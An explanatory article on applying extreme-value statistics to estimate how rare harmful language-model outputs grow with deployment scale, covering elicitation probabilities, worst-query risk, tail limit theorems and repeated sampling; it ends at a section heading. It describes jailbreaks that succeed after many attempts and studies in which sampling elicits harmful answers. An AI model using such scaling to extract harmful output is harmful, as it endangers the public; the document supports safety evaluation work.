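# Extreme-value statistics and the worst case among many AI outputs

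## Why can a system pass its tests and still fail in use?

Extreme-value statistics studies the largest or smallest of many random draws rather than their average. Hydrologists use it to estimate, from only a few decades of records, how high a river will rise in the worst year of a century. Since 2025 researchers have applied the same mathematics to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They want to estimate how bad the worst of millions or billions of replies will be, using a test that contains far fewer.

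To test a model before release, a developer usually picks a behaviour that the model should never show, such as giving instructions for making a poison gas. The developer then collects queries (inputs to the model) that might bring out the behaviour and checks the model's output for each one. If no output shows the behaviour, the model passes. According to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), such test sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries.

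Deployed models receive far more queries than a test set holds. Newsio's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT to hit 700 million weekly users* (2025) reports OpenAI's own count of more than 3 billion user messages a day in August 2025. A year later, OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) put the number of people using ChatGPT above 1 billion. EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) reports an outside estimate of 61.35 billion ChatGPT sessions in September 2026, or about two billion a day. That estimate is rough because, as Search Engine Journal's *Report Puts AI At 76B Monthly Sessions, Drops Search Engine Comparison* explains, it adds web visits to mobile-app sessions and leaves out desktop apps, and one session can contain many messages. But the order of magnitude is not in doubt, and even one subject brings in far more queries than a test set does. Health care accounts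 for more than 5% of all ChatGPT messages, according to OpenAI figures in Medical Economics' *40 million people now use ChatGPT daily for health questions* (2026).

A model can pass its tests and still fail in use because the test queries differ in kind from the ones users send, which statisticians call distribution shift. It can also fail when the queries are of the same kind, because users send so many more of them. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* gives the example of a jailbreak (a technique for getting round a model's refusals) that looks useless after thousands of attempts in a test but works after a million in deployment. Extreme-value statistics addresses this second problem, in which the test is too small.

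### What a clean test rules out

Suppose a random query produces the unwanted behaviour with some unknown probability $q$, and a developer runs $m$ independent trials without a single failure. The chance of such a clean run is $(1-q)^m$. If $q$ were so large that this chance fell below 5%, the clean run would be a surprising piece of luck, so the usual convention is to rule out values of $q$ that large. The boundary lies where

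$$(1-q)^m = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad m\,\log(1-q) = \log 0.05 \approx -3.$$

For small $q$, $\log(1-q)$ is about $-q$, so $q \approx 3/m$. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If $m$ independent trials produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about $3/m$.

A clean test of 1,000 queries therefore bounds the failure rate at 0.3%, which at three billion messages a day would mean nine million failures daily. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but a developer can't tell from this test. The bound falls only in proportion to the number of trials, so bounding the rate at one in a billion by counting would take about three billion clean trials. That is a full day of ChatGPT's 2025 traffic, with every output graded.

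Counting takes this many trials because each one yields only a yes or a no. An output that was nearly harmful counts the same as one that had no chance of being harmful. To get more information from each trial, one has to look at where the randomness comes from.

### Two sources of chance

Chance affects both which queries users send and how the model responds to each one. A language model builds its text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software then usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. So a model can refuse a query the first time it is sent and answer the same query the second time.

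Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, argue that existing safety tests vary the queries but mostly ignore randomness in the outputs. They sent 313 plainly harmful requests, with no jailbreak wording, to several small open models. With greedy decoding, which removes randomness by always choosing the most probable token, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 random outputs per request, 74.0% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

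An automatic judge graded those outputs, and even a very good judge will make mistakes over 10,000 draws. One false alarm per 10,000 safe outputs would be enough to flag well over half the requests. However, the same judge flagged only 17.9% of requests for another model, Olmo-3-7B, which would be very unlikely if it made false alarms that often on Olmo's outputs. So most of the effect is probably real, unless Llama's safe answers are much harder to grade.

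### Elicitation probability

The number that separates the two sources of chance is the elicitation probability. For a query $x$, it is the probability that one sampled output shows the behaviour:

$$p(x) = \Pr(\text{an output sampled for } x \text{ shows the behaviour}).$$

Each query $x$ has its own probability $p(x)$ that a single output fails. The rate $q$ from the rule of three is the average of $p(x)$ over all the queries that might arrive.

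In a clean test every trial is a zero, and a thousand zeros contain no pattern to extend. The elicitation probabilities of the same thousand queries are a thousand different numbers, some far larger than others, even though none of them led to a failure on the day. An invented example shows how much this can matter. Take two models, each tested on 1,000 queries:

- In model A, every query has an elicitation probability of $3.7 \times 10^{-7}$.
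- In model B, 900 queries are at $10^{-7}$, 90 at $10^{-6}$, nine at $10^{-5}$ and one at $10^{-4}$.

The probabilities add up to the same total in both models, so each passes the test with a probability of about 99.96%, and a developer who counts failures cannot distinguish them. But in model B, each tenfold step in rarity comes with a tenfold rise in elicitation probability. If that pattern continued, one query in a million would have an elicitation probability of 0.1, and a user who found it would get the behaviour in roughly ten tries. Each of model A's queries would need about 2.7 million tries. Nothing in the 1,000 queries guarantees that the pattern continues, and most of the theory of extremes is about when such an extension is legitimate.

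Such small probabilities are hard to measure by sampling many outputs for one query and taking the fraction that fail. The rule of three also applies here, so 10,000 outputs without a failure only show that $p(x)$ is below about $3 \times 10^{-4}$. In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues instead calculated the probability of a particular harmful sentence. Because the model computes a probability for every token, this takes only one pass through the model, however small the probability, and the model never has to generate the sentence. They acknowledge that the probability of one fixed sentence may not match the probability of useful harmful instructions in general.

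### Three measures of risk

Given $n$ queries $x_1, \dots, x_n$ in deployment, Jones and colleagues define three quantities that a developer might care about.

The worst-query risk is the largest elicitation probability among them:

$$\max_{i \le n} \; p(x_i).$$

The worst case is roughly a measure of the best jailbreak anybody will find. It matters most when a user can send the same query repeatedly or share it with others.

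The behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold $\tau$:

$$\Pr\big(p(x) > \tau\big).$$

With a high threshold, this measure counts only queries that routinely bring out the behaviour. It is a rate, so unlike the other two measures, it does not grow with $n$.

The aggregate risk is the probability that at least one of the $n$ queries, each answered once, yields the behaviour:

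$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} \big(1 - p(x_i)\big).$$

The product is the chance that every output is fine. It is the measure to use when even one failure would be catastrophic.

A model can be likely to fail over many queries even when no single query is risky. Suppose it receives a million queries a day, each with an elicitation probability of $10^{-6}$. The chance that all million outputs are fine is $(1 - 10^{-6})^{1{,}000{,}000}$, which is about $1/e$ or 37%, so the chance of at least one failure is 63%. Angell and colleagues use the same numbers in a footnote and correctly conclude that such a model would produce one harmful output a day on average. But they also approximate the probability of at least one failure by multiplying the number of queries, $n$, by the elicitation probability, which would make it 100%. This approximation works only when the product is well below 1. It is too high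 here because some days bring two or three failures and others bring none.

The table sets this case beside two other invented deployments of a million queries, with the threshold $\tau$ at 0.01.

| Elicitation probabilities | Worst-query risk | Behaviour frequency | Aggregate risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| All queries at 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 0 | 63% |
| One query at 0.5, the rest at 0 | 0.5 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 50% |
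| 1,000 queries at 0.02, the rest at 0 | 0.02 | 1 in 1,000 | over 99.99% |

Blocking one query would remove all the risk from the deployment in the middle row. The top row has no such query to block, so the only remedies are to make the model better everywhere or to check its outputs. The aggregate risk is always at least as large as the worst-query risk, since one bad query is enough for a failure, and it can be hundreds of thousands of times larger, as in the top row.

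### One curve behind all three

All of these measures depend on how elicitation probabilities are spread across queries, and the survival function is the handiest description of that spread. For any random quantity, $S(x)$ is the probability that one draw exceeds $x$, so for elicitation probabilities $S(\tau)$ is the behaviour frequency at threshold $\tau$. The area under the curve, $\int_0^1 S(x)\,dx$, is the average elicitation probability $q$. The aggregate risk, averaged over which queries arrive, is $1 - (1-q)^n$.

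For the worst-query risk one reads the curve the other way round. The $1/n$ quantile, written $Q(n)$, is the value that one draw in $n$ exceeds:

$$S\big(Q(n)\big) = \frac{1}{n}.$$

Among $n$ draws, on average one lies above $Q(n)$, so the largest should fall near $Q(n)$. The largest of $n$ independent draws stays below $x$ only if every draw does, which has probability $(1 - S(x))^n$. At $x = Q(n)$ that is $(1 - 1/n)^n$, or about 37% again, so the largest draw exceeds $Q(n)$ nearly two times in three. It exceeds $Q(10n)$, the level that suits a deployment ten times the size, about 10% of the time, and it falls short of $Q(n/10)$ less than once in 20,000 deployments. Jones and colleagues use $Q(n)$ as their forecast of the worst-query risk. Even with perfect knowledge of the curve, that forecast would be somewhat off, and usually too low, because the riskiest query that actually arrives depends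 on chance.

A test of 1,000 queries shows the curve fairly well down to a survival probability of 1 in 100, but poorly at 1 in 1,000, where the only evidence is a single query. A deployment of a million queries depends on $Q(1{,}000{,}000)$, which lies well beyond the data, so any forecast has to extend the curve. Limit laws for the largest of many draws restrict the shapes the extension can take. The Gumbel-tail method of Jones and colleagues uses one of those shapes and fits it to the ten highest test scores.

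All this assumes that the draws are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that they don't affect one another and all come from one distribution, which is the same in the test as in deployment. Jones and colleagues state this assumption openly, and their misuse experiments were built to satisfy it. They generated all the queries for a given substance from one prompt, then split them into "evaluation" and "deployment" sets. In real use, people copy prompts that work, which makes queries depend on one another and changes how extremes must be calculated. The mix of queries also changes over time. OpenAI reports that the share of ChatGPT messages devoted to making or analysing images and other media rose to 7.8% after it released a new image generator in April 2026. OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* adds that people use ChatGPT for about twice as many kinds of work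 six months after signing up.

The rule of three depends on the same assumption, so going back to counting failures doesn't avoid the problem. Jones and colleagues suggest that data from a beta test, where real users try the model before its full release, can partly close the gap between test and deployment queries, but not when the queries change over time.

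## How fast does the largest of many draws grow, and when is the growth predictable?

A forecast of the worst-query risk can be wrong because the 1/n quantile $Q(n)$ grows faster or slower than expected, or because the largest draw lands far from $Q(n)$ by chance. Both errors depend on the distribution of the maximum.

### The distribution of the maximum

Let $M_n$ be the largest of $n$ i.i.d. draws, and let $F(x) = 1 - S(x)$ be the probability that one draw is at most $x$. For the maximum to stay at or below $x$, every draw has to:

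$$\Pr(M_n \le x) = F(x)^n = \big(1 - S(x)\big)^n \approx e^{-n S(x)}.$$

The equalities hold for every $n$, and the approximation is good wherever $S(x)$ is small. The exponent $nS(x)$ is the average number of draws above $x$. *Extreme value statistics of correlated random variables* (Majumdar, Pal and Schehr, 2019) defines the typical value of the maximum as the level where this average is one, which is $Q(n)$. For large $n$, the maximum exceeds $Q(n)$ about 63% of the time, with a 37% chance that exactly one draw lies above it and a 26% chance that two or more do.

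The same formula gives the whole spread of the maximum. On average, $c$ of the $n$ draws exceed the level $Q(n/c)$, so the chance that the maximum stays below that level is about $e^{-c}$. This chance is 5% when $c$ is 3.0 and 95% when $c$ is 0.051, so the largest of $n$ draws lies between $Q(n/3)$ and $Q(19.5n)$ nine times in ten. These two levels are the typical maxima of samples whose sizes differ by a factor of 58.

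The table applies this to five standard distributions. The normal draws are measured in standard deviations from the mean, and the exponential draws in multiples of the mean. A lognormal draw is $e$ raised to the power of a normal draw. The Pareto distribution is the simplest power law, and the table uses the one with $S(x) = x^{-2}$ for $x \ge 1$.

| One draw | $Q(10^3)$ | $Q(10^6)$ | $Q(10^9)$ | Largest of a million, nine times in ten |
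|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | 0.999 | 0.999999 | 0.999999999 | 0.999997 to 0.99999995 |
| Normal | 3.09 | 4.75 | 6.00 | 4.53 to 5.32 |
| Exponential | 6.9 | 13.8 | 20.7 | 12.7 to 16.8 |
| Lognormal | 22 | 116 | 403 | 92 to 205 |
| Pareto, exponent 2 | 32 | 1,000 | 31,600 | 578 to 4,416 |

Going from a thousand draws to a billion doesn't quite double the typical maximum of normal draws. It triples the exponential one and multiplies the Pareto one by a thousand. The formulas behind the rows are short. For exponential draws $S(x) = e^{-x}$, so $Q(n) = \log n$ (all logarithms here are natural). A Pareto distribution with exponent $\alpha$ has $Q(n) = n^{1/\alpha}$. The normal distribution has no simple formula, but Gasull, Jolis and Utzet (2013), in *On the norming constants for normal maxima*, prove that

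$$2\log n - \log(4\pi \log n) < Q(n)^2 < 2 \log n.$$

For a million draws this puts $Q(n)$ between 4.74 and 5.26, and the true value is close to the lower end.

The lognormal and Pareto rows show the risk of relying on a test of only 1,000 queries. Their typical maxima at that size are 22 and 32, a difference well within the scatter of either. At a billion draws, the typical maxima differ by a factor of almost 80.

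How fast the largest draw grows depends only on the right-hand tail of the distribution, and we can infer little about that tail from where most of the draws fall. *Forecasting extreme outcomes*, an introduction to extreme-value theory for forecasters, uses human height as its example. Height follows a normal distribution only out to two or three standard deviations from the mean, so a forecaster who assumes normality throughout will underestimate the height of the tallest person in the world.

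### Growth and scatter

A maximum can be predictable in two senses. A forecaster may know the growth curve $Q(n)$, and the largest draw may also reliably fall close to that curve. In the Pareto row, the curve is known to be $Q(n) = \sqrt{n}$, which gives 1,000 for a million draws, but the largest draw can easily be 600 or 4,000. More test data would not reduce this uncertainty, because it comes from which draws the deployment will happen to contain.

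Scatter behaves differently in different tails. For exponential draws, the distance from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the maximum is

$$Q(19.5n) - Q(n/3) = \log 58.4 \approx 4.07$$

at every sample size. For Pareto draws the ratio of the two percentiles stays fixed instead, at about $58^{1/\alpha}$. That is 7.6 for an exponent of 2 and 58 for an exponent of 1. For normal draws the distance shrinks, from 1.14 standard deviations at a thousand draws to 0.80 at a million and 0.65 at a billion.

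Ottolini (2020), in *Oscillations for order statistics of some discrete processes*, gives the exact condition under which the scatter vanishes. The distance between the maximum and some growth curve tends to zero (in probability) if and only if, for every fixed $y > 0$,

$$\frac{S(x+y)}{S(x)} \to 0 \quad \text{as } x \to \infty.$$

The ratio is the chance that a draw already above $x$ also exceeds $x + y$. As $x$ grows, this chance tends to zero for normal draws, so a draw that passes a very high level almost never gets much further. For exponential draws it equals $e^{-y}$ at every $x$, and for Pareto draws it tends to 1 as $x$ grows.

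The range of the maximum runs from $Q(n/3)$ to $Q(19.5n)$, so its width is the amount by which the growth curve rises over a 58-fold change in sample size. The scatter therefore narrows if the curve flattens and widens if it steepens.

When tails are heavier than the exponential but lighter than a power law, the scatter of the maximum widens as the number of draws grows. Majumdar and colleagues work out the case of tails like $e^{-x^\delta}$, where the scatter narrows for $\delta > 1$ and widens for $\delta < 1$. For example, $S(x) = e^{-\sqrt{x}}$ has $\delta = 1/2$ and $Q(n) = (\log n)^2$. The typical maximum is 48 for a thousand draws, 191 for a million and 429 for a billion, while the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile widens from 64 to 120 to 176. The scatter still shrinks relative to the maximum, so whether the maximum counts as predictable depends on whether a forecaster cares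 about absolute or relative error.

Taking logarithms turns a power-law tail into an exponential-type tail: if $X$ has a power-law tail with exponent $\alpha$, then $\Pr(\log X > z)$ is about $e^{-\alpha z}$. *Tail Annealing for Heavy-Tailed Flow Matching* (2026) uses this fact to make the tails of data lighter before training a generative model on it. For the largest of many Pareto draws, the 95th percentile is about $58^{1/\alpha}$ times the 5th, regardless of how many draws there are. On the log scale, this ratio becomes a width of about $4.07/\alpha$, which makes the same uncertainty look smaller on a chart.

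### Three possible limits

At any fixed level $x$, $F(x)^n$ tends to 0 if a draw can exceed $x$ and to 1 if it can't, a limit that *Large deviations of the maximum of independent and identically distributed random variables* (2015) calls "disappointingly trivial". To get an informative limit, one has to follow the maximum as it grows, by subtracting a centring constant $b_n$ and dividing by a scale constant $a_n > 0$. The Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem concerns the case in which some choice of constants gives a limit $G$ that does not put all its probability on one value:

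$$\Pr\left(\frac{M_n - b_n}{a_n} \le z\right) \to G(z).$$

In that case $G$ must belong to one family, up to a shift and a change of scale:

$$G(z) = \exp\left\{-(1 + \xi z)^{-1/\xi}\right\}, \qquad 1 + \xi z > 0.$$

Only the tail index $\xi$ affects the shape. At $\xi = 0$ the formula takes its limiting value, $\exp(-e^{-z})$. The limiting distribution is Gumbel when $\xi = 0$, Fréchet when $\xi > 0$ and Weibull when $\xi < 0$. The table gives each in its traditional form.

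| Limit | $G(z)$ | $\xi$ | Tails that lead to it | The largest of $k$ draws from $G$ behaves like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel | $\exp(-e^{-z})$ | 0 | normal, exponential, gamma, lognormal | one draw plus $\log k$ |
| Fréchet | $\exp(-z^{-\alpha})$ for $z > 0$ | $1/\alpha$ | Pareto, Cauchy, Student's t | one draw times $k^{1/\alpha}$ |
| Weibull | $\exp(-(-z)^{\beta})$ for $z < 0$ | $-1/\beta$ | uniform, beta | one draw divided by $k^{1/\beta}$ |

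The theorem resembles the central limit theorem, under which averages of many draws follow a normal distribution if the draws have a finite variance. For maxima, a finite variance doesn't guarantee a limiting distribution, so the theorem holds only if one is assumed to exist.

The last column of the table shows why there are so few possible limits. If we divide $nk$ draws into $k$ batches of $n$, the overall maximum is the largest of the $k$ batch maxima. When $n$ is large, each batch maximum follows $G$ after rescaling, and so does the overall maximum, with different constants. The largest of $k$ draws from $G$ must therefore also follow $G$, with only a shift and a stretch, and very few functions have this property. *Extremes and Records* (2019), a set of lecture notes, lists how each of the three limits meets this requirement exactly for every $k$. The Gumbel limit only shifts, which is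 why exponential maxima keep a fixed width. The Fréchet limit only stretches, so Pareto maxima keep a fixed ratio. In the Weibull case, $z$ is negative and measures the distance below an upper bound, and that distance shrinks.

The French mathematician Maurice Fréchet found the limit for power-law tails in 1927. *Limiting forms of the frequency distribution of the largest or smallest member* (1928), by Fisher and Tippett, derived the full family of limits from the batch argument. Leonard Tippett worked for the British Cotton Industry Research Association, where he had noticed that the strength of a thread depends on its weakest fibres. Reversing the sign of every value turns the smallest into the largest, so one theory covers both. In 1943 the Soviet mathematician Boris Gnedenko proved the result rigorously and gave necessary and sufficient conditions for a distribution to lead to each limit.

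Those conditions concern only the far tail. A power-law tail leads to the Fréchet limit, and an unbounded tail that falls off smoothly and faster than any power law usually leads to the Gumbel limit. When the draws have a finite upper bound, the maximum has a Weibull limit if the probability of getting within a distance $\epsilon$ of the bound falls as a power of $\epsilon$. If that probability falls faster, for instance like $e^{-1/\epsilon}$, the limit is Gumbel, as Majumdar and colleagues point out. Elicitation probabilities can't exceed 1, so their maximum can't have a Fréchet limit, but it could have either of the others.

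For smooth distributions there is also a recipe for the constants. Wadsworth, Tawn and Jonathan (2010), in *Accounting for choice of measurement scale in extreme value modeling*, state it in terms of $h(x) = S(x)/f(x)$, where $f$ is the probability density:

$$b_n = Q(n), \qquad a_n = h(b_n), \qquad \xi = \lim h'(x),$$

with the limit taken as $x$ approaches the upper end of the distribution. The function $h$ looks obscure, but differentiating $S(Q(n)) = 1/n$ shows that $h(Q(n))$ is the slope of $Q$ when one plots it against $\log n$. So the scale of the scatter, $a_n$, is the current growth rate of the maximum, and $\xi$ measures how that rate changes as the maximum climbs.

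Exponential draws have $h(x) = 1$, so the rate is constant and $\xi = 0$. Pareto draws have $h(x) = x/\alpha$, so the rate rises in proportion to the level and $\xi = 1/\alpha$. Uniform draws have $h(x) = 1 - x$, so $\xi = -1$. Normal draws have $h(x)$ close to $1/x$ at high levels, so the rate keeps falling, but more and more slowly, and $\xi$ is zero in the limit.

### Exceedances over a high threshold

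A test of 1,000 queries has only one maximum, and nobody can estimate a tail from one number. A second theorem makes it possible to use all the highest scores. August Balkema and Laurens de Haan published it in 1974 and James Pickands in 1975. Choose a threshold $u$ and keep only the draws that exceed it. As $u$ rises towards the upper end of the distribution, the amounts by which those draws exceed $u$ approach a generalized Pareto distribution:

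$$\Pr(X - u > y \mid X > u) \approx \left(1 + \frac{\xi y}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}.$$

At $\xi = 0$ the right-hand side becomes $e^{-y/\sigma}$, an exponential distribution. The scale $\sigma$ depends on the threshold. The theorem covers the same distributions as the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem, with the same $\xi$.

In three cases the approximation is exact at every threshold. For exponential draws, $S(u+y)/S(u) = e^{-y}$, so the excess over any threshold has the same distribution as an ordinary draw. For Pareto draws,

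$$\frac{S(u+y)}{S(u)} = \left(1 + \frac{y}{u}\right)^{-\alpha},$$

which is the formula above with $\xi = 1/\alpha$ and $\sigma = u/\alpha$. The higher the threshold, the larger the typical excess. For uniform draws, the excess is itself uniform between 0 and $1-u$, so it gets smaller as the threshold rises.

The theorem matters for forecasting because it supplies a formula for the part of the curve beyond the data. Put the threshold at $u = Q(m)$, the level that one draw in $m$ exceeds. Setting $S(u + y)$ equal to $1/n$ and solving for $y$ gives

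$$Q(n) \approx Q(m) + \sigma\,\frac{(n/m)^{\xi} - 1}{\xi},$$

or $Q(m) + \sigma \log(n/m)$ when $\xi = 0$. A deployment a thousand times larger than $m$ therefore has a typical maximum above $Q(m)$ by

- $1.9\sigma$ if $\xi = -0.5$
- $5.0\sigma$ if $\xi = -0.1$
- $6.9\sigma$ if $\xi = 0$
- $10\sigma$ if $\xi = 0.1$
- $61\sigma$ if $\xi = 0.5$.

An error of 0.1 in $\xi$ on either side of zero changes the rise by 30 to 45%, and only the few highest scores in a test can be used to estimate $\xi$. The Gumbel-tail method assumes $\xi = 0$ instead of estimating it. This value corresponds to a straight line on a plot of $\log S(x)$ against $x$.

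### Distributions without a limit

Some familiar distributions have no limit of this kind. Counts are the usual example. Their maximum is always a whole number, and if the tail falls steeply from one whole number to the next, no rescaling can smooth out the steps. Ottolini shows that the maximum of $n$ draws from a Poisson distribution (the standard model for counts of rare events) almost always takes one of two neighbouring values when $n$ is large. The split between the two never converges, because as $n$ grows the probability gradually moves from the lower value to the higher, then to the one above that, and so on.

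Even this pattern appears only with a very large number of draws. For a Poisson distribution with a mean of 1, the largest of a million draws is 8 with a probability of 32%, 9 with 57% and 10 with 10%, so three values still have substantial probability. For geometric counts, such as the number of failures before a first success, the maximum stays spread over many values and again has no limiting distribution.

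We can still calculate the distribution of the largest draw, since $F(x)^n$ holds for discrete draws too. We can also often treat a discrete distribution as a rounded version of a continuous one that does have a limit. *Minimization I.I.D. Prophet Inequality via Extreme Value Theory* (2024) notes that this works for the Poisson and geometric distributions. A developer who counts harmful outputs per query has discrete data, but elicitation probabilities computed from token probabilities are close enough to continuous to be treated as such.

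Tails heavier than any power law are a more serious exception. Wadsworth and colleagues give the standard example, $S(x) = 1/\log x$ for $x > e$. Here $Q(n) = e^n$, so the typical maximum of 1,000 draws has 435 digits, and one more draw multiplies the typical maximum by $e$. The maximum varies too widely for any shift and stretch to compensate. When two draws from such a distribution both exceed a very high level, one is usually far larger than the other, a related property that *A Pareto tail plot without moment restrictions* (2023) calls the "single huge jump". Taking logarithms solves the problem in this example, because $\log X$ has an ordinary power-law tail with exponent 1. According to Wadsworth and colleagues, no other power transformation would work.

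### Slow convergence

Where a limit exists, the maximum may approach it slowly. Fisher and Tippett remarked that the normal distribution reaches its limit "with extreme slowness". In 1979, Peter Hall showed that the largest gap between the exact distribution of a rescaled normal maximum and the Gumbel limit lies between $C/\log n$, for some positive constant $C$, and $3/\log n$. No other choice of the constants $a_n$ and $b_n$ gives a faster rate. For exponential draws, the gap is only of order $1/n$.

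The gap shrinks slowly as $n$ grows, but it is already small at a thousand draws. Gasull and colleagues lowered the upper bound on the gap to $1/\log n$ by centring the maximum at $Q(n)$ itself and choosing a better scale constant. They computed gaps of about 1.5 percentage points for a thousand draws and 0.5 for ten billion, so a sample ten million times larger makes the approximation only about three times better.

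The choice of constants matters more than one might expect. With $L$ as shorthand for $\sqrt{2\log n}$, a common textbook formula is

$$b_n = L - \frac{\log\big(L\sqrt{2\pi}\big)}{L}.$$

Lei, Ma and Tian (2025), in *Revisit on the convergence rate of normal extremes*, prove that with this formula and $a_n = 1/L$ the gap shrinks only in proportion to $(\log\log n)^2/\log n$. At a million draws the formula gives 4.77, close to the true 4.75. Majumdar and colleagues print a version that omits the term $\log(4\pi)/(2L)$ from the correction. Their version gives 5.01, a level that only one normal draw in 3.6 million exceeds.

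Far out in the tail, an approximation can also have a large relative error even when its absolute error is small. The chance that the largest of 1,000 normal draws exceeds 5 is 0.03%. The Gumbel approximation, even with the constants that Gasull and colleagues recommend, gives about 0.15%, five times too high. The absolute error is about a tenth of a percentage point, well within the published bounds. Majumdar and colleagues warn that the limits describe only typical fluctuations of the maximum and that unusually large ones need a separate theory. A safety case that rests on the chance of an exceptionally bad deployment concerns these unusually large fluctuations.

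### Extrapolating from a finite sample

The limit theorems describe what happens as $n$ goes to infinity, but every deployment has a finite size. In the invented model B, elicitation probabilities rise tenfold with each tenfold step in rarity. If this pattern continues, $Q(n) = n/10^7$, which is power-law growth with an exponent of 1. This growth has to stop at ten million queries, where the probability reaches 1. The model's limit is therefore not Fréchet, but a power law is still the right description for any deployment of far fewer than ten million queries.

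A forecaster who knows the correct limit can still go wrong. Suppose her data come from a normal distribution, and she knows exactly that $Q(1{,}000)$ is 3.09 and that $Q$ is growing there by 0.297 per unit of $\log n$. She also knows that normal maxima have a Gumbel limit, so she sets $\xi$ to zero and extends the curve at that constant rate. For a million draws she forecasts $3.09 + 0.297 \times 6.91 = 5.14$, but the true value is 4.75. For a billion she forecasts 7.19, a level that a normal draw exceeds about once in three trillion, but the true value is 6.00.

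With lognormal draws, the forecaster's estimates would be too low instead of too high. The same procedure gives 67 for a million draws and 112 for a billion, while the true values are 116 and 403. Both distributions have the Gumbel limit, but that does not make a straight-line extension accurate. The Gumbel approximation at each sample size uses the growth rate for that size, and she only has the rate for 1,000 draws. Between a thousand draws and a billion, the growth rate of the maximum falls from 0.297 to 0.162 for the normal distribution and rises from 6.5 to 65 for the lognormal.

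One remedy, which Fisher and Tippett proposed in 1928, is to approximate the normal maximum by a sequence of limits in which $\xi$ depends on $n$ and tends to zero. In the notation of Wadsworth and colleagues, this means using $h'(Q(n))$ in place of its limit. For normal draws, $h'(Q(n))$ is $-0.08$ at a thousand draws, $-0.04$ at a million and $-0.03$ at a billion. With $\xi = -0.08$, the forecaster would predict 4.65 for a million draws and 5.54 for a billion. These are much closer than her earlier forecasts, but now too low. She would also wrongly conclude that no draw can exceed about 6.7.

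Another remedy is to change the scale of measurement. Hall showed in 1980 that squaring normal maxima improves the rate of convergence from $1/\log n$ to $1/(\log n)^2$, and *Moments convergence of powered normal extremes* (2016) extends this result to averages. The tail of a squared normal draw is nearly exponential, so a straight line in $\log n$ fits the largest squared draw far better. If the forecaster squares her values, extends the line and takes the square root, she gets 4.71 for a million draws and 5.91 for a billion. These are by far her most accurate forecasts, but she could choose the right power only because she knew the distribution.

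With real data, the shape parameter $\xi$ is unknown, and the choice of scale can change its estimate. Wadsworth and colleagues estimated the wave height that the North Sea should exceed once in 100 years, using the highest value from each week of records. An engineer could just as well analyse the square of the height, which is proportional to the drag force on an offshore platform. The heights gave an estimate of 14.66 metres, with a 95% confidence interval from 13.63 to 16.35. The squared heights, converted back to metres, gave 16.27, with an interval from 14.51 to 18.92. The estimated $\xi$ was $-0.12$ for the heights and $0.11$ for their squares, so only the first analysis implied a maximum possible wave height. The two intervals overlap, but the forecasts move further apart as the period lengthens.

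Wadsworth and colleagues therefore estimate the power transformation along with the rest of the model, so that uncertainty about the scale widens the forecast's range. Jones and colleagues faced a similar choice for language models, and they fix one scale in advance. They use the elicitation score $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$ and extend the tail in a straight line on that scale.

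## What happens when one query is answered many times?

The simplest set of outputs to study consists of $r$ answers to one query. Suppose that the software starts afresh each time, with new random numbers and no memory of earlier answers, so that the outputs are independent. Each one then shows the unwanted behaviour with the same elicitation probability $p$. All $r$ outputs are fine with probability $(1-p)^r$, so

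$$\Pr(\text{at least one failure}) = 1 - (1-p)^r \approx 1 - e^{-pr}.$$

This is again the formula for a maximum, because if a harmful output scores 1 and a harmless one scores 0, the largest of $r$ scores is 0 only when every score is 0.

If each output for a query has a probability $p = 10^{-4}$ of failing, the chance of at least one failure is 1% after 100 outputs, 9.5% after 1,000 and 63% after 10,000. It reaches 95% at about 30,000 outputs, or $3/p$, which is the rule of three solved for the number of outputs. With greedy decoding, repeating the query gives the same output, so a tester learns nothing from it.

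### Mixing easy and hard queries

Real test sets contain queries with very different elicitation probabilities. Call the share of queries that show no failure in $r$ outputs the clean share. On average it is

$$C(r) = \mathbb{E}\big[(1-p)^r\big],$$

where the average runs over the queries. Each query's own chance of staying clean falls exponentially with $r$. The average can fall much more slowly, because the queries that fail easily soon drop out and the clean ones that remain have smaller and smaller $p$.

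The Beta distribution, a standard family for quantities between 0 and 1, makes the calculation easy. Its density is proportional to $p^{\alpha-1}(1-p)^{\beta-1}$, and a small $\alpha$ piles up probability near zero. Multiplying the density by $(1-p)^r$ simply adds $r$ to $\beta$, which gives the exact result

$$C(r) = \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)} \cdot \frac{\Gamma(\beta+r)}{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta+r)} \approx \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\, r^{-\alpha}.$$

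Here $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions, and the approximation holds only when $r$ is well above $\beta$. The clean share therefore falls roughly as $r^{-\alpha}$.

For $\alpha = 0.3$ and $\beta = 1$, the table compares the clean share of this population with the chance that a single query stays clean.

| Outputs per query | One query, $p = 0.1$ | One query, $p = 0.001$ | Clean share of the Beta population |
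|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 99% | 44% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 90% | 22.5% |
| 1,000 | practically 0 | 37% | 11.3% |
| 10,000 | practically 0 | 0.005% | 5.7% |

In this population, the chance that $p$ lies below a small value $x$ is $x^{0.3}$. After $r$ outputs, the queries that are still clean are mostly those with $p$ below about $1/r$, so they make up a share of about $r^{-0.3}$. Each tenfold increase in $r$ therefore roughly halves the clean share, since $10^{-0.3}$ is almost exactly one half.

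The average elicitation probability in this population is 0.23. If every query had that value, the share of queries still clean after 100 outputs would be about four in a trillion rather than 22.5%. Four in a trillion is also the chance that 100 *different* random queries, each answered once, all come out clean. The aggregate-risk formula $1-(1-q)^n$ therefore applies to different random queries, and it badly overstates the risk from repeating one randomly chosen query.

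### A power law in search of an explanation

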